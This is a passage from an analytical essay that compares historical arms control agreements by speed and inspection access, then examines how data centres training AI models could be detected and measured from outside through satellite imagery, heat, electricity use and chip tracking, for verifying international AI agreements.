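The treaty's clearest success was reducing fallout. By United Nations estimates, the world's average yearly radiation dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the natural dose, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. The treaty was only partly responsible, since much of the radioactive material already in the air would have settled or decayed without it, but a few more years of testing like 1961 and 1962 would have added more. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Some large underground tests also leaked debris across borders, and Washington and Moscow each accused the other of breaking the treaty.

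This success removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. According to the National Academies, governments made little serious effort to achieve one until 1977. Countries that had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons criticised the delay at conferences on the treaty in 1975 and 1980. Continued fallout might have forced the nuclear powers to accept a complete ban sooner, but years of public alarm had not produced one by 1963, and the dispute over inspectors would have remained.

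### Whether effort moved because of the limits

What Smith warned of happened in the 1970s, but the SALT limits did not start it. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967. President Lyndon Johnson had authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, partly so that American missiles could overwhelm Soviet defences, and the first Minuteman III missiles went on alert in August 1970. The number of American missile warheads rose by more than 80 per cent between the end of 1969 and the end of 1971, before the Interim Agreement.

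Diversion is more plausible on the Soviet side. During the talks the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. It then stopped expanding that force and put more warheads on each missile. But American officials had predicted in 1969, three years before the freeze, that the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on its large SS-9 missile by 1978. The freeze probably made MIRVs more attractive to Soviet planners, who might well have wanted them anyway.

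Effort shifts most easily to a permitted activity that is a good substitute for the restricted one, as may happen with AI developers under a cap on large training runs. An extra warhead served much the same purpose as an extra missile, and underground tests could show whether most warhead designs worked. The ABM Treaty left fewer alternatives because it allowed each country only two defence sites and required further talks before either deployed defences based on new physical principles. The reference article *SALT Treaties* credits it with preventing a costly race in missile defences, although agreement had been easier because both sides doubted whether the available systems were worth their price. The United States completed one site in North Dakota and mothballed it in 1975. Yet the treaty did not slow the growth of offensive forces, even though defences had been a main justification for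 MIRVs.

A limit can also increase activity elsewhere when military leaders ask for new programmes in return for their support, as the safeguards of 1963 show. A contemporary assessment of SALT I, in an archive that the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) published, reports that the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs would accept the agreements only with vigorous research and modernisation of permitted forces. They also wanted money for the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine system. Some of these programmes would probably have gone ahead anyway, but the agreements gave their supporters a stronger claim on the budget.

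Even allowing for such bargains, the test ban was better than no ban, because atmospheric tests did harm that underground tests mostly avoided. The case for the Interim Agreement is weaker. Without it, the Soviet Union might have kept adding silos and put MIRVs in those too, leaving both countries with larger arsenals. But that depends on how long Soviet leaders would have continued building, and the agreement did nothing to stop MIRVs, the weapon that did most to make a first strike attractive.

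## Whether haste or secrecy set the limit: other agreements compared

Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in ten days and SALT I in about 900, but neither agreement provided for inspectors. If haste had kept inspectors out of the test ban, the SALT I delegations should have had time to agree on some. One comparison proves little, but other agreements also differ in how quickly governments reached them and how much access they allowed.

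| Agreement | Time taken | Could outsiders check it without entering? | Inspectors agreed? | Parties equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1 December 1959 | Seven weeks, after 16 months of preparatory talks | Partly | Yes, anywhere and at any time | Twelve states, including both superpowers |
| Missile withdrawal from Cuba, 28 October 1962 | Six days | Missiles yes, warheads no | Khrushchev agreed, Castro refused | The superpowers were, Cuba was not |
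| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 25 July 1963 | Ten days, after years of earlier talks | Mostly | No | Yes |
| UN resolution on weapons in orbit, 17 October 1963 | Four weeks | Probably | No | Yes |
| Cuts in fissile material production, 20 April 1964 | Three months | Only in part | No | Yes, with the United States ahead |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 10 April 1972 | Three years and eight months | No | No | Yes |
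| SALT I, 26 May 1972 | Two and a half years | Yes | No | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 8 December 1987 | Two years and nine months, after an earlier round failed | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tactical nuclear withdrawals, 5 October 1991 | Eight days | Hardly | No | In form, with the Soviet Union near collapse |
| US-North Korea Agreed Framework, 21 October 1994 | Four months | Partly | Yes, at the frozen sites | No |
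| Framework on Syria's chemical weapons, 14 September 2013 | Three days | No | Yes | The negotiators were, Syria was not |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Most mark the opening of the talks that succeeded, or the first public offer or demand.

### Cuba, orbit and plutonium

Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba six days after Kennedy demanded it on television, and to let United Nations representatives verify the work. But nine months later he would not allow a single inspector into the Soviet Union. Inspectors in Cuba would have learned little, because American aircraft had already photographed the missile sites and the missiles were about to leave.

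Khrushchev had not consulted Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, who refused to admit inspectors when the UN secretary-general, U Thant, came to Havana at the end of October. Instead of inspections, American aircraft photographed the empty launch sites, and Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck, where crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could count them. The Americans counted 42, which matched the Soviet figure.

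Some doubts remained. The U.S. State Department's *Index* to its records on Cuba lists discussions of missiles hidden in caves and of a proposed UN inspection system for the Caribbean. Soviet forces also had roughly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons on the island, which the Americans could not count because they did not know about them. The Soviets took the warheads home that December, and Washington learned of them only decades later.

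The resolution on weapons in orbit took four weeks. Gromyko told the UN General Assembly on 19 September 1963 that his government wanted to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. On 17 October the Assembly adopted *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) without a vote. The resolution welcomed the Soviet and US governments' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space and called on all states to refrain from putting them in orbit.

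Domestic politics shaped the form of this promise more than verification did. At a meeting of senior American officials on 8 October, Under Secretary of State George Ball reported that Kennedy did not want an executive agreement, because a UN resolution "would avoid Congressional problems," according to the Office of the Historian's summary. Some officials, apparently in the Defense Department, had preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" to leave room for nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Secretary of State Rusk replied that everyone would take the phrase to cover all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States meant anything else, it should stay out.

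American officials thought they could check the promise not to put bombs in orbit from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* quotes a 1966 report that judged it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program". But tracking stations follow a satellite's path and cannot see inside it. From 1965 the Soviet Union tested a missile that travelled part of the way round the Earth before coming down. McNamara said in 1967 that it broke no promise, since it did not complete an orbit and probably carried no warhead in tests, though he had to infer that there was no warhead. Keeping the promise also meant giving up little, because bombs in orbit were harder to control and aim than missiles on the ground.

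The cuts in fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, were harder to check. On 21 January 1964 President Johnson offered to close more plants if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides." His officials had just found a problem with inspecting the closures they had already scheduled. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, explained that a reactor due to close at Savannah River was essentially the same as four that would keep running, so an inspector who examined it would learn how the others worked. Rusk and McNamara asked whether an inspector could stand in the doorway to see if anyone was operating the reactor, or monitor the electricity going in, and Seaborg saw no problem with that.

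The Soviet side did not take up the offer. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered Khrushchev's reply on 2 March. According to source notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Thompson, by then back in Washington, remarked that the reply ignored Johnson's suggestion about inspecting closed plants. Dobrynin said he had no instructions, but that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament."

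On 20 April both leaders announced cuts. Johnson's would reduce American plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent over four years, including earlier reductions, according to the Office of the Historian. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev had promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors but did not say how much he would cut uranium production. He called the step useful but "not a disarmament measure", which under Dobrynin's rule also excluded inspectors.

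A satellite might show whether work continued on a reactor, but it could not measure how much uranium an enrichment plant produced. Even the promise about reactors was hard to check, because Khrushchev's message did not name the two he meant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, three Soviet plutonium reactors started up in 1964, 1965 and 1967. They may not have been the reactors he meant, so the dates do not show a breach.

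Johnson nevertheless grouped the cuts with the test ban, the hotline and the space resolution, calling them all first steps "down the pathway to disarmament" in his *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964). The next step, a complete end to production for weapons, did not follow. American presidents had wanted one since Eisenhower, and the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) describes Barack Obama still seeking it half a century later.

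### Where governments let inspectors in

The Antarctic Treaty is the strongest evidence against the view that Soviet leaders objected to inspection as such. Twelve governments signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, and Article V forbids nuclear explosions there, including underground ones. Article VII lets the original parties send observers to any station at any time, with complete freedom of access to its buildings, equipment and supplies, and to ships and aircraft unloading there. American observers visited Soviet stations under this rule in 1964.

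Khrushchev's government thus accepted unlimited inspection of a ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica while its diplomats in Geneva were resisting a few visits a year to sites in the Soviet Union. Antarctica was not Soviet territory, and its research stations had no missiles nearby. The stations' occupants had no military programme to protect and some reason to want assurance that nobody else was starting one.

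North Korea did have something to protect, and the Agreed Framework of 1994 gave inspectors access to only part of it. The crisis began in 1993, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored nuclear waste. Samples might have revealed how much plutonium the country had separated. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1994, while the United States was considering sanctions and military action, former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted the talks. American and North Korean negotiators signed the framework in Geneva on 21 October.

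Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and to let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return it would receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. The inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years. But the framework let North Korea put off the visits that might have revealed its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium away from the frozen site. The framework collapsed, and at the end of the year North Korea expelled the inspectors.

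Syria had less room to bargain. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and President Obama threatened air strikes. Secretary of State John Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, met in Geneva on 12 September and agreed two days later on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. It called for inspectors to have an immediate and unfettered right to visit any site. Russia could agree to this without exposing anything of its own, and the Syrian government depended on Russian support. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, and the last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014.

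This was far more access than Khrushchev ever offered inside the Soviet Union, and it came within weeks, but it did not end the programme. A right to visit any site is less useful when only the host knows which sites matter, and inspectors could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. A joint investigation by the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate held the government responsible for another sarin attack in April 2017.

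Pressure on a weaker party does not always produce access. Cuba was weaker than either superpower and under an American blockade, but Castro refused to admit inspectors. Washington could accept his refusal because the missiles had to leave by sea, past American ships. There was no comparable way to observe sealed waste sites in North Korea or chemical stores in Syria.

### Promises that nobody could check

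On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range (tactical) nuclear weapons from ships and overseas land bases, except for some air-delivered bombs in Europe, and would destroy the ground-launched weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, made similar pledges on 5 October. The two leaders signed no agreement and offered no way to check that the pledges were kept.

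These pledges do not fit the claim that fast agreements cover only what outsiders can see. They covered thousands of small warheads, which fit in ordinary bunkers and are among the hardest weapons to count from above. Haste mattered because a failed coup in August had shaken the Soviet state, and talks on how to inspect warhead stores might have outlasted it. But the haste made the pledges broader than a negotiated treaty would probably have been.

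Both leaders wanted the result whatever the other did. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that a small team in Moscow drafted the reply, and that a paramount concern was control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. A government afraid of losing its warheads to a breakaway republic had reason to bring them home even without American inspections. American officials later came to doubt that Russia had done everything it promised, and they had no agreed way to find out. The United States kept its own options open too. Sokov and Potter report that it held warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage and decided to retire them only in 2010.

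The Biological Weapons Convention was negotiated slowly, yet compliance with it could not be verified. Britain proposed separating biological from chemical weapons in August 1968, and Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme in November 1969. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its insistence on a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon, and the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It forbids governments to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use, but provides for no inspections. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

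The Soviet Union broke the convention on a large scale. Within two years of signing, it was setting up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts suspected a military cause but could not prove it from outside the country, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged one only in 1992.

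The Biological Weapons Convention required little of the United States, since Nixon had already renounced the weapons. The risk was that other countries would cheat, and the Americans had only their promise not to. Leaders accept restrictions they cannot check when they want to follow them anyway or think a rival would gain little by cheating. The same reasoning made the 1991 pledges easy to offer. In the biological case, the Americans badly misjudged how much the Soviet leadership would expect to gain from cheating.

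### Telling a weapon from its civilian relative

Biopreparat could hide because a fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe build a theory of arms control around this problem, using two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If military and civilian uses look alike, the other side has to look more closely to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, a close look reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

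| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, for example long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection, for example nuclear materials |
| Many uses | Agreement possible with observation from outside or limited inspection, for example warships | "Dead zone", for example cyber weapons |

They test the theory on 24 military technologies, which give 29 episodes because some changed category over time. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, and five are neutral.

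Vaynman and Volpe explain the timing of SALT I differently. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so American officials wanted extensive inspections of both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets flew from large, well-known launch centres, and the Americans stopped asking for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe give this change more weight than the improvement in satellites, which other scholars have emphasised, as Vaynman did in her earlier article with Coe. The two are hard to separate, because silos helped a government tell missiles from space rockets only if it could photograph them.

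A decade of intermittent talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement, which weakens the view that governments mainly need more time. The talks failed in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. But from the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. A 1984 report to Congress said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections of space systems could disclose information at "an unacceptable risk."

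The theory is less secure in the dead zone. It predicts that governments will reject most agreements there, yet they reached the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as moderate support because its lack of verification made it a flawed agreement. That description is fair, but the theory is hard to refute if both the absence of a treaty and a flawed treaty count as support.

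It also addresses a narrower question than the one that divided the superpowers in 1963. American seismologists were trying to tell a bomb from an earthquake, and neither is a civilian technology. The MIRV problem was to tell a missile with one warhead from a missile with several, and both are military. The Partial Test Ban Treaty removed the need to tell peaceful explosions from military ones by banning both. Governments can always avoid telling two uses apart by restricting both, if they are willing to give up the civilian one.

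Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, because military AI will look like civilian AI from outside and close inspection could expose secrets across the armed forces and the economy. They expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest restricting what states do with it instead, since others can observe the effects of an action, though only after the damage. A limit that applied equally to civilian and military systems would reduce the need to tell the two apart, but inspections could still expose secrets.

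### How Soviet policy changed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A first round of talks began in November 1981 and ended two years later, when the Soviet delegation walked out over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The second round lasted only about three months longer than the negotiations for SALT I, yet it produced a treaty that let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases.

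Gorbachev had begun to accept inspection before that. In January 1986 he endorsed on-site verification in a public disarmament plan. That summer his government let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site, and in September it agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on Soviet soil. He wanted to spend less on weapons and end the country's isolation, and he worried less than Khrushchev had that visitors would see Soviet weaknesses.

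Under the INF Treaty, each side listed its missiles and the sites that held them, and the other sent teams to check the lists and watch the missiles being destroyed. By June 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Each side could also make short-notice visits to the listed sites, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The Americans had once asked for 20 inspections a year under a test ban, but those teams would have gone wherever the ground had shaken, rather than to sites the host had listed.

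Some inspections were needed to tell permitted missiles from banned ones, which satellites could not do. A factory at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The United States had proposed a right to inspect suspect sites almost anywhere, but after the Soviets accepted, it withdrew the idea in the summer of 1987 because intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet teams asking to see American facilities. Gorbachev's agreement to give up the whole class of missiles also made such inspections less necessary, since any missile of that class seen anywhere would be a violation. Vaynman and Volpe add that both governments worried about inspectors observing other weapons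 and plants, and that ending the visits after a set period limited this exposure. Inspections ended in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and no inspector had a right to look. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

By 1987, the Soviet leadership minded foreigners seeing its bases less, and wanted an agreement more, than when its delegation walked out in 1983. Technology cannot explain the breakthrough, because an SS-20 was no easier to tell from other missiles in 1987 than in 1983.

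### How well each explanation fits

In these eleven cases, the speed of negotiation was almost unrelated to whether governments agreed to inspectors. They did so in three of the eight fast agreements and one of the three slow ones. If the Antarctic Treaty is classed as slow because of its preparatory talks, the count becomes two of seven fast agreements and two of four slow ones, which slightly supports the haste explanation. That explanation would still have to account for SALT I and for Syria, where three days of talks produced a right for inspectors to go anywhere.

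Outside this group, too, more time did not bring inspectors into a test ban. According to an official history from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), one American official urged a new effort at a complete ban after Khrushchev fell in October 1964, and thought verification requirements could "probably be adjusted without jeopardy to our security". Governments did not finish a complete ban treaty until 1996.

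It matters more whose secrets the inspectors would have seen. In seven of the agreements, proper inspection would have meant visiting the superpowers' own laboratories, factories, launch sites or bases. Only the INF Treaty provided for it. In the other four the sites were in Antarctica or in a weaker country, and governments agreed to inspection in three, with Castro the exception. If the four agreements with inspectors had fallen at random among the eleven, the chance that at least three would land in this second group is

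[C(4, 3) × C(7, 1) + C(4, 4)] / C(11, 4) = 29/330 ≈ 9%

So even in a random sample a pattern this strong would turn up by luck about one time in eleven.

The secrecy explanation holds, but in a narrower form than writers on AI usually give it. Soviet leaders refused inspection only where it would expose their own forces, until a new leader decided that the exposure was worth accepting. Weaker states let inspectors in under pressure and tried to keep them away from what mattered most. Haste probably helped persuade the American and Soviet leaders to skip verification in 1991. But the claim that quick agreements restrict only what each side can check from outside is wrong as a general rule, because the 1964 cuts and the 1991 withdrawals went well beyond that.

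These cases are well-known agreements rather than a random sample, and the count excludes talks that failed, such as those on a missile freeze and on anti-satellite weapons. Weakness and secrecy are also hard to separate, since the countries that admitted inspectors under pressure were not the ones with the most to hide from a rival of equal strength. The Soviet Union was a party to nine of the eleven agreements, so the table is closer to a record of one government's policy, and one change in it, than to eleven independent tests.

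## What can be seen of AI development from outside

Even if a government keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centres, its rivals can photograph the buildings, estimate how much electricity a site draws, follow the trade in chips and talk to people who have worked there. How much they can learn about AI this way depends on what physically happens inside.

A data centre for large AI models contains thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, mounted in servers and linked by a fast network. In a training run the chips work on one model together. Each processes its own share of the data, and then they exchange results and adjust the model before the next round, about once a second. A single fault can hold up all of them. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser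 (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

In inference, small groups of chips answer separate user requests and do not need to synchronize with one another. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load near the chips' rated power for days or months, while the load from inference varies with users' requests. In both cases, nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove from the building.

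*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement by the cooperation each one needs.

| Category | What it requires | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or no access to the suspected country | Remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers |
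| Access-dependent | The suspected country's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Agreed rules on chips | Tracking where chips are, automatic reports from chips |

Their first category is wider than the usual meaning of the term, since it includes informants.

### From compute to megawatts

An agreement might limit training runs by their total floating-point operations (FLOP), which no camera can count. Outsiders would have to look for the chips and power that a run of that size needs. The number of chips is

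N = C / (F × u × t)

where C is the total FLOP, F is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform, u is the fraction of that it achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. With F at 10¹⁵, u at 40 per cent and a run of 100 days, 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 40 megawatts (MW). That is close to what H100s use. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 of them at about 150 MW, of which the chips themselves take 70 MW and the rest goes to other parts of the servers and the network.

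Newer hardware needs less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips and uses up to 824 MW for its computing equipment, or 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent. Chinese chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or 2.1 kW each. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from operations on 8-bit numbers, which it believes most leading training runs now use. An H100 can perform nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second.

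| Hardware | 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days | 10²⁷ FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 1.4 kW | 40 MW | 11 MW | 400 MW | 110 MW |
| As at Stargate Abilene | 12 MW | 3 MW | 120 MW | 32 MW |
| As at Huawei Horinger | 31 MW | 8 MW | 310 MW | 84 MW |

The last two rows leave out cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent. The figures in both rows would also roughly double if the developer used 16-bit numbers, which chips process about half as fast.

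A violator who trains for a year instead of 100 days needs little more than a quarter of the power. Violations of a low limit are even harder to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. With hardware like Abilene's, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run lasting 100 days would take about 150 H100-equivalents and 120 kilowatts, and the equipment would fit in one or two shipping containers.

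### Measuring a site from satellite images

Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centres, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The analysts then estimate the power from the cooling equipment:

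IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from visible details, such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW.

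Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. The errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, with its estimates falling between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. But it partly tuned the model on the comparison figures, so the errors could be larger at an unfamiliar site.

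Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Buildings of Amazon's standard design have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Estimating a site's compute from its power adds another uncertainty, because nobody can see the chips from above. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner is thought to have bought. An analyst who assumed a site used the same chips as Abilene, when it actually used the same chips as Horinger, would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

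The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed data center construction in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images also made its original target of opening by the third quarter of 2025 look unrealistic.

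The same report examined xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW against a published figure of 300 MW. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW. The report's author inferred that another substation of similar size would supply about the same, and the utility's later announcement confirmed this. The report is not fully independent support for Epoch AI's method, because its author had worked on the Epoch AI project.

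Construction is the easiest stage to follow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but long enough for satellites to photograph the work many times. The Federation of American Scientists report found that little changes on the outside once the building is finished, though some signs of activity remain. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* judged that a building at Horinger was operating, based partly on coloured smears on its cooling fans in an image from August 2026. Spinning fans leave these smears because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. The smears show that the cooling is on, but not what the chips are computing.

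### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Measuring a known site is much easier than finding a hidden one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the cooling equipment of a large data centre is hard to hide. Yet on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database concentrates on the largest sites and does not try to include every one, so the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden.

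Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or other databases, then looks for it in images. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the analysts searched Madison County, saw freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres near one that Meta was building in Ohio. None of these companies was trying to hide a building from a foreign government. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, analysts probably could not reliably find even very large data centres from images alone without knowing roughly where to look.

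Joshua Clymer built a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, but small data centres may be harder to recognise because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and the cooling for a 100 kW site looks like ordinary air conditioning.

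A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. Suppose the country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centres. A program that recognised all ten and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce about 1,010 suspects, 99 per cent of them false alarms. Analysts could rule out many of these by studying the images more closely, but they would want the rest inspected in person. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites.

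These results also depend on nobody hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Such sites would use about 8 to 81 MW if their chips were as efficient as Abilene's. Their conclusion is based on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

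Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. They concluded that a rival would be much more likely to notice it during construction or maintenance than in operation. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables of the necessary size. Training also needs frequent repairs by hand, so boats would have to keep returning. A violator could more easily use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

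### Heat

Infrared cameras could help show whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures throughout the day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for finding hidden sites, but say that building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water could defeat it.

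Seawater can dilute the heat of a large cluster below what a satellite could pick out. If a current carries it away, the average warming is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × h)

where P is the heat released, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster across the current, and h is the depth over which the water mixes. For 200 MW, a current of 0.17 metres a second, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, Teague and colleagues obtain about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. In a lake or a sheltered bay, by contrast, they estimate that 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

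The prospects on land are better but less studied. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that takes infrared images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out individual buildings and probably some of their equipment. The Federation of American Scientists report leaves its use on data centres to future research. Even a good infrared image would show only how much heat a building gives off at one moment, which can be the same for training and inference.

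### Electricity supply

A data centre's electricity use limits how much computing it can do. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain grid data by espionage or install devices to measure the supply, then estimate the number of operations from the energy used. The estimate depends on knowing which chips the data centre has and how heavily it uses them. Average consumption at the sites in Epoch AI's database is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

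Other businesses also use large, steady amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. The estimate for data centres above 100 kW is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about 100 kW.

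A site that generates its own power may not appear in the grid's records, though aerial photographs can show its generators. xAI had sought permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35. A foreign government could not count on flying over a closed site, but a good satellite image can also show turbines.

### Chips, money and people

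A large data centre needs chips that few companies can make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Sales records, customs data and bank transfers can therefore show who bought large numbers of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

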